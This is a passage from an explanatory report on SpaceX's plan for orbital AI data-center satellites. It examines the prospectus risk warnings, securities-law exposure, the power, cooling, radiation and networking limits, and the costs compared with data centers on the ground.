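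SpaceX expects one Starship to carry up to 60 Starlink V3 satellites, but each of the two orbital flights carried 26. Test flights don't need to be full, so the smaller loads don't indicate a problem, but SpaceX has yet to show that Starship can deliver 100 tons.

The gap between Starship flights fell from 66 days between Flights 13 and 14 to 46 days between Flights 14 and 15. Johnsen said in August that SpaceX was expanding its factories and preparing several launch pads in Texas and Florida to support thousands of flights a year. The company also plans another site in Louisiana. Also in August, Musk said Starship could be flying at least once a day within "probably a year from now" (Fortune, 2026).

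Suppose Musk is right, and every one of those flights carries 100 tons of AI1 satellites:

365 flights × 100 tons × 70 kilowatts per ton = 2.6 gigawatts a year.

That would be a lot of computing to put into orbit, but less than SpaceX plans to add on the ground in 2027. It would also leave no Starship capacity for anything else. SpaceX needs Starship to launch its new Starlink satellites, which bring in revenue now, and NASA is counting on a version of it to land astronauts on the Moon as early as 2028.

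## What risks does SpaceX itself disclose?

Reuters published the first quotations from SpaceX's confidential draft on 21 April 2026, in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). SpaceX wrote that its plans for AI computing in orbit relied on "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". Three months earlier, Musk had called AI data centers in space "a no-brainer". SpaceX kept the warning in its public prospectus and made it more specific. Companies routinely include such warnings when they sell shares, so this one is weak evidence about the odds of success, and the conditions SpaceX attached to it are more informative.

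### From the draft to the public prospectus

The warning in SpaceX's March draft registration statement (*DRS*) covered orbital computing and industry in orbit, on the Moon and on other planets. By 1 June, SpaceX had extended it to chip manufacturing and "human augmentation systems", and had added that some of these plans may need technologies "that do not exist". SpaceX did not say which plans. Orbital computing is probably not the main one, since solar panels, radiators and AI processors all exist, though nobody has combined them at this scale.

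The warning about Starship changed more. SpaceX had already called its growth strategy "highly dependent" on the rocket, and by June it had added that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." In the same passage, it softened its description of the Starship program's past from "delays or failures" to "delays or challenges".

SEC staff probably prompted some of the rewriting. They sent their first comments on 24 April, and the agency released the letters on 13 July. In *Post-mortem*, Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) compared the letters with SpaceX's revisions and found that the revisions matched the comments in areas that included risk factors. The first letter had 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 IPOs. Other large companies have received more, including Alibaba, which received 86 in 2014.

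### What could stop the satellites

SpaceX says Starship could still launch some early compute satellites without full reuse, but more slowly and at higher cost. The company therefore needs full reuse mainly to make the plan profitable. To achieve it, SpaceX has to develop heat shields that survive repeated re-entries, refurbish rockets quickly, and build more launch sites and fuel plants. It has so far caught one upper stage and flown none twice, so most of this work remains unfinished.

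SpaceX also warned in the prospectus that it might not get the approvals for a million satellites on acceptable terms, or at all. The FCC removed one obstacle in November, but SpaceX still needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches and re-entries. FAA rules did not allow Starship to fly back to its launch site without a waiver. The FAA must have permitted at least one such return, because SpaceX caught the upper stage in Texas in November, but the company will need permission for thousands.

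When discussing conditions in space, SpaceX wrote that neither it nor anyone else had "operated or attempted to operate orbital AI compute". This is true of anything close to the size of a data center, but too broad as written. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*, the startup Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 processor into orbit in November 2025 and ran a Google language model on it the next month.

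SpaceX expects to have little chance to repair or upgrade the computers in orbit, so a failed part could permanently reduce capacity. It also says that its satellites wear out sooner than the computers they carry, so it would have to discard working processors. The Next Web raised the opposite problem, that the chips could become outdated before the satellites wear out, because new designs arrive every two to three years and the old chips are hard to replace in orbit.

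SpaceX usually does not insure its satellites or rockets. A Starship loaded with 100 tons of AI1 satellites would carry about 58, and the company would bear the whole loss if the launch failed.

SpaceX also says it lacks enough chips for orbital AI at scale, which needs "significantly more than are currently available to us". At the time of the prospectus, it bought all its GPUs through individual purchase orders and had no long-term contracts with its direct suppliers. Terafab is supposed to fill the gap, but SpaceX warned that the project might fail and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in it. The first satellites will use Nvidia chips, so they do not depend on Terafab.

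SpaceX also says it may put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts and other customers' launches to meet its orbital computing goals. It acknowledges that this could slow the growth of its launch business and lead to lawsuits. Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, or roughly $3.7 billion.

Even working satellites might not find a market. SpaceX names two ways this could happen:

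- Energy on Earth could become much cheaper or easier to obtain, for example through advances in nuclear power.
- Demand for AI could grow slowly enough for data centers on the ground to meet it.

SpaceX expects years of heavy spending before its AI products and other new ventures become profitable, "which may never occur". It had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March. The IPO has made its need for money less urgent, at least for a while.

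SpaceX's market estimates are limited evidence of demand. AI makes up nearly all of its $28.5 trillion estimate. SpaceX based the AI figure partly on projections of data-center demand by the research organization RAND, and added its own assumptions about prices and how heavily customers would use the computers. It warns that those assumptions may be wrong.

SpaceX also lists Musk's control as a risk. He is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and his votes "limit or preclude" other shareholders' influence. The other shareholders cannot stop him if he keeps spending on satellites after the evidence no longer supports it. His other businesses can also harm SpaceX. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time.

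### Musk's claims beside the warnings

| Date (2026) | Musk in public | SpaceX in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| January, Davos | Space will be the cheapest place for AI within two years, "maybe three at the latest" | The timeline for its new ventures "may be difficult or impossible to determine" |
| January, Davos | Solar power in space is ten times cheaper, because it needs no batteries | Cheaper energy on Earth could make orbital computing much less viable |
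| January, Davos | Orbit will hold more AI capacity than Earth within five years | Data centers on the ground may turn out to be sufficient |
| 2 February | Space is "obviously the only way to scale" | The technology has not been proven at commercial scale, "or at all" |
| 4 August | Launches will start in 2027 | Deployment may begin "as early as 2028" |

The Davos remarks in the table come from The Next Web. SpaceX's comment about the timeline also covers the Moon and Mars, so it is weaker evidence about the satellites than it first appears. A smaller inconsistency is that AI1 has batteries, although constant sunlight should let it carry far fewer than a solar farm needs overnight.

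The dates conflict more seriously. Musk's Davos deadline for orbit to become the cheapest place for AI falls between January 2028 and January 2029, but SpaceX told investors that deployment would begin in 2028 at the earliest. To meet the deadline, orbit would have to become cheapest almost as soon as the first regular satellites arrived. SpaceX would also have very little time to get a fully reusable Starship into routine service, which it says the satellites need to make economic sense at scale.

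When Musk used the words "no-brainer" and "obviously", he excluded the doubts in the prospectus, so someone who heard only him would have had a poor idea of the risk. He may still have been sincere, since a person can expect a project to succeed and also warn that it may fail.

### Are such warnings routine?

American securities law requires a company to describe the important risks of buying its shares. A company that omits a risk may have to compensate investors if it happens, so lawyers tend to list too many. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet* notes that these lists often include acts of God, such as severe weather.

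Before its 2010 IPO, Tesla similarly warned investors that it might face significant delays in designing, building and financing the Model S, the sedan on which its growth depended. It delivered the first cars in 2012, roughly on schedule. Uber warned in its 2019 prospectus that it might fail to develop self-driving cars or might develop them later than its competitors, and it agreed to sell its self-driving unit the following year. The warnings were so similar that investors could not have used them to tell which project would succeed.

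The risk factors show that SpaceX could not rule out failure, which was also true of Tesla and Uber. That is not enough to support The Next Web's suggestion that SpaceX's own engineers and lawyers recognized orbital data centers as an unproven answer to a problem that might not need them. The sentence about full reuse is better evidence, because it names a condition that outsiders can check, when SpaceX could have warned about Starship in general terms, as it did in March.

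### How far the law protects a forecast

Under the safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win damages from a public company over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings alongside it. The safe harbor does not cover forecasts made in connection with an IPO, so SpaceX could not rely on it for its June prospectus.

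Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, IPO buyers can also recover losses from the company if the registration statement contained an important false statement or misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

SpaceX could still defend itself with a separate rule that judges developed, known as "bespeaks caution". The rule can defeat a claim over a forecast if the company gave specific warnings about that forecast. A federal appeals court applied it in 1993 to bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, and said that vague warnings would not be enough. The rule does not protect false statements about present facts, or a company that describes a problem as possible when it knows the problem has already occurred. SpaceX's lawyers therefore had good reason to be precise about Starship.

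Musk's remarks at Davos were not part of the registration statement. An investor who sued over them would normally have to use the anti-fraud rules, which require proof that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. Musk's forecasts since the listing, such as the 2027 launch date, can qualify for the safe harbor if SpaceX pairs them with adequate warnings, so the same risk factors may protect SpaceX more now than they did in June.

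### Why a lawsuit would be difficult

SpaceX's bylaws bar shareholders from suing as a group. According to law professor Mohsen Manesh in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), claims about the IPO prospectus go to the Texas Business Court, which began hearing cases in 2024. Most other securities-fraud claims end up in private arbitration. Manesh thinks the ban on class actions is on firmer legal ground in arbitration than in the Texas court.

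Small investors rarely sue alone because each has lost too little. At the 27 November price of $127.44, for example:

- Loss per share: $135.00 − $127.44 = $7.56
- Loss on 100 shares: $756
- Loss on all 638,888,888 shares, if the original buyers still held them: $4.8 billion

A lower price does not prove that SpaceX misled anyone, and SpaceX could reduce the damages by showing that the stock fell for other reasons. But a loss of $4.8 billion, unlike one of $756, would justify an expensive lawsuit.

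People who bought on the exchange face another obstacle. In a 2023 case about the software company Slack, the Supreme Court ruled that Section 11 covers only shares sold under the registration statement in question. SpaceX's existing shareholders could start selling their older shares in August. Once those mixed with the IPO shares, a later buyer could rarely prove which kind they owned. The investors' law firm Cohen Milstein raised this concern about early lock-up releases in *Locked Out* (2026).

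### Complaints to the regulator

The teachers' union AFT (2026) wrote to the SEC in May, concerned that SpaceX might not fully disclose what investors needed to know. On 9 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO* (2026) called on the agency to delay the sale until SpaceX filled gaps in its valuation disclosures and dropped mandatory arbitration. The SEC let the sale proceed two days later.

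The shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained on 16 June that SpaceX had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders after the February merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The omission could matter to the satellite plan because SpaceX wants to run its own AI models in orbit as well as rent out computers.

No shareholder suit over the orbital forecasts appears to have become public by early December. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* were certain that someone would challenge the limits on lawsuits, and said the ban on class actions could backfire by leaving SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

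## Can AI computers be powered, cooled and kept running in orbit?

The laws of physics allow AI computers to run in orbit. AI1's solar panels and radiators, as SpaceX describes them, are about the size its computers need, and AI chips did well in early radiation tests. It will be harder to make the satellites as light as SpaceX says, to keep them working when failed chips can't be replaced, and to connect them with links fast enough to train large models. Nobody has yet run a full rack of AI processors in orbit, so the evidence comes from calculations, ground tests and much smaller satellites.

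### Power: enough sunlight for most of the year

At 1,361 watts of sunlight per square meter, panels that turn 20% of it into electricity produce 272 watts per square meter, so AI1's 150 kilowatts would take

150,000 ÷ 272 = about 550 square meters.

AI1's panels have a slightly lower output of 250 watts per square meter, Quartz reported, which puts their area at about 600 square meters. That fits easily on a satellite 70 meters wide and 20 meters tall. The reported output corresponds to an efficiency of only 18%. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) assumed 22% for the panels on current Starlink satellites. SpaceX therefore does not seem to need better solar cells than it already flies.

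On its Starmind page, SpaceX says the satellites will capture continuous solar power. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, this is true for about nine months of the year. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the geometry. A satellite stays out of the Earth's shadow as long as the angle between the Sun and the plane of its orbit is larger than β, where

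sin β = Earth's radius ÷ orbit's radius = 6,378 km ÷ 6,978 km, so β = 66°.

A satellite that follows the line between day and night usually stays well above that angle. But because the Earth's axis is tilted, its angle falls to about 59° around one solstice. For roughly three months, AI1 would pass through the Earth's shadow on every 97-minute orbit, for up to 20 minutes each time. In an ordinary low orbit, it could spend 35 minutes of each orbit in shadow. Dawn-dusk orbits above roughly 1,400 kilometers avoid the shadow all year, but radiation is stronger there.

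Supplying 120 kilowatts for 20 minutes takes 40 kilowatt-hours of stored energy. Batteries lose capacity with age and wear out sooner if they drain fully, so engineers plan to use only part of their rated capacity. Turyshev's ranges for these losses imply that AI1's batteries would weigh 0.2 to 1.3 tons, on a satellite of about 2 tons. SpaceX could instead switch the computers off while the satellite is in Earth's shadow, which would lose only about 4% of the year's computing.

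Panels also age. Radiation degrades the cells, and *Space AI* (2025) describes how tiny impacts from dust and debris erode the surface. Turyshev expects panels to keep 75% to 95% of their original output at the end of a mission, and the electronics that deliver the power to lose another 5% to 12%. For a 150-kilowatt array, that leaves

- at best: 150 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 135 kilowatts
- at worst: 150 × 0.75 × 0.88 = 99 kilowatts

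The pumps, lasers and steering need some of this power too. If 150 kilowatts is the output of new panels, an old AI1 might not be able to supply its computers with the full 120 kilowatts. More panels would solve the problem but add weight. SpaceX will need them anyway if it keeps to the 160-kilowatt average that Musk reportedly gave in July, which takes at least 640 square meters of panels before any losses.

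### Why a vacuum does not cool a computer

A thermos flask keeps coffee hot because the vacuum between its walls lets very little heat escape. A satellite has the same problem, because its heat can leave only as infrared light, which every warm surface gives off. The amount depends on the temperature and area of the surface. For a flat panel that radiates from both faces,

P = 2εσT⁴A

- P is the heat the panel sheds, in watts.
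- ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the surface radiates.
- σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.
- T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).
- A is the area of one face, in square meters.

With an emissivity of 0.9 and a temperature of 330 kelvins (57°C), each square meter sheds about 1,210 watts, so 120 kilowatts takes about 100 square meters. Because the temperature enters to the fourth power, a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller:

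| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter | Area for 120 kW | Area for 150 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 827 W | 145 m² | 181 m² |
| 318 K (45°C) | 1,044 W | 115 m² | 144 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 1,210 W | 99 m² | 124 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 1,532 W | 78 m² | 98 m² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 1,913 W | 63 m² | 78 m² |

*AsterMind V1* (2026) cites a separate estimate that about 4 square meters of panel can shed 4 kilowatts at 45°C. The formula gives the same result when the emissivity is lowered to 0.86, the value used in that estimate.

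The radiator also absorbs heat. If SpaceX keeps it edge-on to the Sun, it catches little sunlight, but the Earth emits infrared at about 240 watts per square meter. At 600 kilometers, a panel standing on edge would absorb roughly 110 watts per square meter from the Earth. The area needed to shed 120 kilowatts at 57°C then rises from 99 to about 109 square meters.

### Are AI1's radiators big enough?

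AI1's radiators cover up to 110 square meters, according to TechSpot and Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. That is almost exactly the area needed for the average load at 57°C. At the 150-kilowatt peak, the radiators would have to run at about 73°C, or the coolant would have to absorb some heat until the load fell.

This assumes that the 110 square meters count only one face of each panel. If they count both, AI1 has half as much panel, which would have to run at about 114°C to shed 120 kilowatts. AI processors cannot run with coolant that hot. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a research organization's assessment, notes that current chips automatically slow down at about 83–85°C. Coolant must be 15 to 25 degrees colder than the chip, which limits it to perhaps 40–60°C.

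Musk gave a higher operating temperature in a January post on X, writing that GPUs are designed to run at 370 kelvins, or 97°C (quoted in van Berkel, 2026, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*). At that temperature AI1 would need little more than 60 square meters of radiator, but according to Forethought's figures the chips would already have slowed down. SpaceX gave AI1 a much larger radiator, which suggests that its engineers are working with a lower temperature.

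A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Philip Johnston, who runs the startup Starcloud, describes using one to move heat from 60°C coolant to a 100°C radiator. Even a perfect pump would use about 14 kilowatts to move 120 kilowatts of heat this way, and real pumps use considerably more. Forethought thinks it would not be worth the trouble.

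The higher power Musk announced in July also makes cooling harder. A 110-square-meter radiator would have to reach about 79°C to shed 160 kilowatts. AI1 would need about 145 square meters of radiator to stay at 57°C, so SpaceX must either enlarge the radiators or find chips that tolerate hotter coolant.

The International Space Station's radiators, which critics often point to, are large mainly because they run cold, so their size does not show that AI1's are too small. The station's main cooling system sheds roughly 70 kilowatts across 422 square meters of radiator, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Tom's Hardware. That is 166 watts per square meter, while AI1 would shed 1,091. Forethought puts the ammonia leaving the station's radiators at about −40°C. At that temperature, the formula gives about 300 watts per square meter, and the Earth's heat cancels about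 a third of it.

Musk replied to critics that it is "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", citing the thousands of Starlink satellites in orbit. Those satellites are useful evidence, but each handles much less heat than AI1 would. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the panels of the current model, the Starlink V2 mini, produce about 28 kilowatts in full sunlight, less than a quarter of AI1's average computing load.

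AI1's shielding and spare cooling loops reduce the danger from debris but do not remove it. Forethought found no confirmed Starlink failure from a debris strike in roughly 27,000 satellite-years of operation. But AI1's panels and radiators together cover about 700 square meters, compared with about 100 for a Starlink V2 mini's solar panels, so AI1 will be hit more often.

On the ground, even Google and Meta use about 7% to 10% of their electricity for cooling. SpaceX says its satellites will cut this overhead by a factor of ten. The claim is plausible, because a radiator needs pumps but no chillers or fans. But it covers only electricity, and the main drawback of cooling a satellite is the weight it adds.

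### The weight problem

SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton puts AI1 at 1.7 to 2.1 tons. Turyshev lists how much power, heat and energy existing spacecraft hardware handles for its weight. Applied to AI1, those ranges give:

| Part of AI1 | Turyshev's range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Solar arrays, 150 kW | 30–165 watts per kg | 0.9–5.0 tons |
| Radiators, 110 m² | 2–10 kg per m² | 0.2–1.1 tons |
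| Batteries for 20 minutes of shadow | 32–191 usable watt-hours per kg | 0.2–1.3 tons |
| Total | | 1.3–7.4 tons |

Even with the lightest hardware in every row, only 0.4 to 0.8 tons remain for the computer, frame, thrusters and lasers. A rack of this kind weighs roughly 1.5 tons on the ground. Nvidia's space version, Kyber Galaxy, is supposed to weigh a third as much (NVIDIA, 2026), or about half a ton. AI1 can therefore reach its published weight only if almost every part is as light as the lightest hardware that exists.

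Turyshev calculates that a complete satellite in the paper's main example would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, which is 17 to 29 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX is promising at least twice as many kilowatts per ton. The example also has larger surfaces than SpaceX's design. Scaled down to 120 kilowatts, it has about 680 square meters of solar panel and 300 square meters of radiating surface (a two-sided radiator of 150 square meters).

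SpaceX's record is better than these ranges suggest. A V2 mini weighs 575 kilograms and produces 28 kilowatts, or 49 kilowatts per ton, even though its weight includes antennas that AI1 does not need. Going from 49 to 70 would be an improvement of about 40%, which is plausible for a new design. But the 49 is the panels' output in full sunlight before any losses, and no Starlink satellite has to carry a rack of processors or shed 120 kilowatts of heat continuously. Starcloud has a similar target for its planned Starcloud-3, which would produce 200 kilowatts and weigh about three tons.

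Whether AI computers can run in orbit depends heavily on their radiators. Forethought calculates that the space station's radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. At that rate, AI1's would weigh more than 9 tons. Forethought thinks thin carbon-fiber panels could shed around 175 watts per kilogram, cutting the weight to 0.7 tons, but nobody has flown such radiators at the scale of a data center. Notebookcheck reported in July that the first AI1 prototypes would fly in early 2027, and those flights may be the first real test.

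### Radiation

Fast-moving particles, mostly protons, damage electronics in two ways. Over the years they build up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until the chip stops working properly. A single particle can also flip a bit, changing a number in memory or during a calculation. Makers of space electronics often use radiation-hardened chips, but van Berkel rules them out for AI because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind.

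Google tested an ordinary AI chip instead, for Suncatcher, its own project to put AI computers in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues aimed a proton beam at a Trillium, one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), while it was running. They estimated that a chip behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum would receive about 150 rads a year in a sun-synchronous orbit (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), or 750 rads in five years. The results were:

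| What happened | Dose | Compared with the orbital dose |
|---|---|---|
| Memory began to show irregularities | 2,000 rads | almost 3 times the five-year dose |
| Other tests still ran correctly | up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested | 20 times the five-year dose |
| Undetected calculation error | about every 17 rads | about 9 a year per chip |
| Memory error too large to correct | about every 44 rads | about 3 a year per chip |
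| Chip crash | about every 5,000 rads | about once in 33 years |

Lasting damage therefore looks like a small problem. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a box of it around a compact computer might add 100 kilograms.

The undetected errors matter more, because nothing alerts the operator to them. The researchers estimate about one such error per three million answers, if each answer takes one second. A user would rarely notice, since most flipped bits change a model's output slightly or not at all. Training is more sensitive because the errors can enter the model itself. If each chip has nine errors a year, a system of 100,000 chips has about 100 an hour. Google's researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

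Forethought more optimistically estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, while Google's test implies at least 30 times as many. Even the higher rate is manageable for answering requests, since software can reload a model or restart a job, but the disagreement means the question isn't settled. Google tested only one company's chip and used only protons, but heavier particles from outside the solar system also hit satellites. SpaceX will fly Nvidia's chips, which may respond differently.

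### What Starcloud's satellite has shown

Starcloud's 60-kilogram satellite, Starcloud-1, has been in orbit since November 2025. It carries an H100, an Nvidia processor designed for data centers on the ground. Starcloud wanted to test whether such a chip could work reliably despite the vacuum, radiation and repeated heating and cooling, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*.

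The H100 has run Gemma, a small Google language model, and a version of Gemini, Google's main one. Starcloud says the satellite was also the first spacecraft to train a language model. The satellite used nanoGPT, a very small program for teaching and experiments, to train the model on the complete works of Shakespeare. It has since begun processing radar images for Capella Space, another satellite company, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*.

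Johnston said a few months after the launch that the H100 had not needed a restart. He added that the power supply and solid-state drives may need more attention. One of the satellite's five Nvidia GPUs, an A6000, failed during the launch. These are the company's own reports, and a few months of running one chip is weak evidence about failure rates.

Starcloud-1 also did not test the kind of cooling AI1 needs. Its engineers submerged the electronics in a material that absorbs heat as it melts, and Johnston acknowledged that this system cannot run continuously. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, while AI1's computers would average more than 170 times as much. Starcloud planned to launch a successor with a large fold-out radiator in October 2026, but that satellite's power, about 8 kilowatts, would also be far below AI1's.

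Chinese companies were earlier in some respects. Guoxing Aerospace reported running a language model in orbit in September 2024 and launched a constellation of 12 computing satellites in May 2025, according to *SpaceMoE* (2026). Together these missions show that AI models can run in space, but nobody has yet shown that a full rack can run there for years.

Nvidia and SpaceX intend to try running AI computers in orbit with Kyber Galaxy, a system that connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors through a central board without cables. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy* that it would launch with SpaceX in 2027.

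### Why training is harder than answering requests

Van Berkel compared a one-gigawatt data center of 8,000 racks with a one-gigawatt system of 8,000 satellites carrying one rack each. The comparison used bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass between one half of a network and the other. In the data center, each rack has 72 fast links to a layered network of switches. Each satellite has only four or six lasers, which reach its nearest neighbors, so data for a distant satellite must pass through many others. Van Berkel assumed that each laser carries 100 gigabits per second, as Starlink's do.

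| 8,000 racks or satellites | Data between the two halves | Delay across the network |
|---|---|---|
| Data center on the ground | 28,800 terabytes per second | 4 microseconds |
| Satellites in a cube | 10 terabytes per second | 600 microseconds |
| Satellites in a flat grid | 2.25 terabytes per second | 1,800 microseconds |

During training, each rack processes its own share of the text and works out how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The racks must then average their results before they can continue. For a model with a trillion parameters, van Berkel's figures imply that about 12 terabytes cross the middle of the network after every million tokens of text:

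- Calculating the step: about 0.003 seconds
- Sharing the results on the ground: 12 ÷ 28,800 = 0.0004 seconds
- Sharing the results in the cube: 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 seconds
- Sharing the results in the flat grid: 12 ÷ 2.25 = 5.3 seconds

The processors in orbit would spend more than 99% of their time waiting. Van Berkel concludes that training there would cost at least 100 times as much as on Earth, but calls this a rough indication. Van Berkel also thinks that even ten years is an optimistic estimate of how long it would take to become competitive.

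Some of these assumptions may be too pessimistic. Developers can process far more than a million tokens between exchanges. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets groups of processors train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. Such methods could greatly narrow the gap, but nobody has used them to train a leading model across thousands of satellites.

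### Suncatcher's answer: fly close together

Google wants to solve the problem with faster links between satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that each link needs about 10 terabits per second, a hundred times what Starlink's lasers carry. Equipment already used in ordinary data centers could reach this by sending 24 colors of light through one telescope at 400 gigabits per second each. But this equipment needs hundreds of times as much light at the receiver as long-range lasers do. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away catches a quarter of the light, and the satellites have to fly close together to receive enough.

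Google's paper describes an example cluster of 81 satellites about 650 kilometers up, all within one kilometer of the cluster's center. Neighbors would be only 100 to 200 meters apart. Each satellite would follow a slightly different orbit, so the cluster would stretch and contract twice on every trip around the Earth, but neighbors would stay close together without using their engines. The Earth's bulge at the equator would slowly distort this pattern. The researchers calculate that to correct for this, a satellite one kilometer from the center would have to change its speed by less than 3 meters per second a year, which takes very little fuel.

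So far Google has tested only the link, on a laboratory bench. It sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction, about a twelfth of the target rate, across a short gap. No one has flown 81 satellites so close together, and one that lost control could hit its neighbors. At the target rate, the links would cut the waiting time in van Berkel's cube from 1.2 seconds to 0.012 seconds, which is still four times as long as the calculation.

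Other designs would connect the computers physically. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of computers and solar panels on a long tether, with 2 to 20 megawatts of computing power. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes one long satellite with the chips built in, where copper wires half a meter long carry 800 gigabits per second. Johnston expects satellites to dock together eventually but sees little reason to hurry, because by then the largest data centers on Earth will have grown too.

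### Answering requests from orbit

None of this stops a satellite from answering requests by itself. Van Berkel estimates that serving a trillion-parameter model takes a handful of racks today and expects more efficient chips to let one satellite do it. Kyber Galaxy helps because its 72 GPUs exchange data inside the satellite, without lasers.

The largest services may still need several satellites working together. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) notes that data centers often split the work, with some servers reading the user's prompt and others writing the answer. The servers that read the prompt must send the others a working memory, which can be large for a long document. If it took up 10 gigabytes, a laser link carrying 100 gigabits per second would need 0.8 seconds to send it. The study proposes a layered arrangement of satellites that accounts for such limits.

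Sending the answers to the ground is easier. A token is about four bytes of text, so a satellite that wrote a million tokens per second would send only 32 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections. Turyshev is more cautious about services that exchange a lot of stored data with the ground. Generated video would take far more capacity than text.

Johnston expects responses to take less than 50 milliseconds to travel, as with Starlink. But satellites that follow the line between day and night are never overhead at noon, so requests made in the middle of the day have to travel farther. The extra delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer.

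### Computers that nobody can repair

When a chip fails in a data center on Earth, a technician replaces it. Forethought reports that Meta recorded 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training a model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Forethought puts the yearly failure rate at about 9%. Counting all 419 failures would give a yearly rate of 17%, so the 9% figure probably excludes faults in cables, software and other equipment.

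If chips failed at 9% a year in orbit and stayed dead, the share still working after five years would be

0.91⁵ = 62%.

A satellite launched with 72 GPUs would have about 45 left after five years. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the panels, radiators and other supporting hardware an operator must launch. That may be too much, because the GPUs would fail gradually and the satellite would still average about 80% of its original computing power over that period. Some of the failures Meta recorded may also have been temporary faults that a restart could fix.

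The true failure rate in orbit could be higher or lower. Radiation and launch vibration add causes of failure, as Starcloud's A6000 suggests. But hardware in orbit isn't exposed to dust, humidity or technicians' mistakes, and servers in Microsoft's sealed undersea data center failed less often than those on land.

Dead GPUs are also easier to tolerate than some other failures, because software can reassign their work to other GPUs. A stuck solar array or a failed power converter could disable the whole satellite. Google's researchers and Johnston both propose carrying spare parts for critical systems and accepting the remaining losses. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) adds that the software that assigns work will have to track each satellite's physical condition, whereas software on the ground usually doesn't need to track power and cooling.

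Starlink satellites last about five years, and Starcloud is designing its own for five or six, long enough for their chips to become outdated. On the ground, operators replace old chips partly because new ones do more work with the same scarce electricity. A satellite's solar power has no other use, so Johnston argues that old chips are worth running for longer in orbit. But a company on the ground can put new processors into the same building and keep its power lines and cooling system. SpaceX would have to launch new solar panels and radiators with every new generation of chips, and the old panels and radiators would burn up in the atmosphere.

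## Would computing in orbit cost less than on Earth?

At today's launch prices, AI computing in orbit would cost roughly 2.5 to 4 times as much as on the ground, according to estimates from 2026. Excluding chips, which cost the same in both places, it would cost about 6 times as much. Analysts who expect orbit to match the cost on the ground give dates between about 2029 and 2040, and they all assume that Starship will cut launch prices by at least 80%. Sunlight in orbit is free, but electricity makes up less than a tenth of the cost of AI computing on the ground. Waiting for a grid connection can cost a developer more than the electricity itself, so avoiding that delay is a stronger argument for orbit than saving on electricity.

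SpaceX did not give a cost for AI1 when it showed the satellite in June, as Tech Times noted in *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), so outsiders have had to estimate it.

### Where the money goes

Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, a study for SemiAnalysis, priced a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs with 2026 technology, once in a building and once on a satellite. The cluster draws 30.5 kilowatts. Dividing their figures by 30.5, and adding up five years of running costs, gives the cost of one kilowatt of computing:

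| Cost per kilowatt over five years | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $32,300 | $32,200 |
| Building, power equipment and cooling | $12,500 | — |
| Satellite, without its computers | — | $49,000 |
| Launch | — | $52,000 |
| Electricity | $4,100 | — |
| Other running costs | $700 | $8,200 |
| Total | about $50,000 | about $142,000 |

The electricity figure is based on a price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers running at 80% of full power, and 35% extra for cooling and other overheads. Electricity makes up 8% of the total cost on the ground, and chips and servers make up about two thirds.

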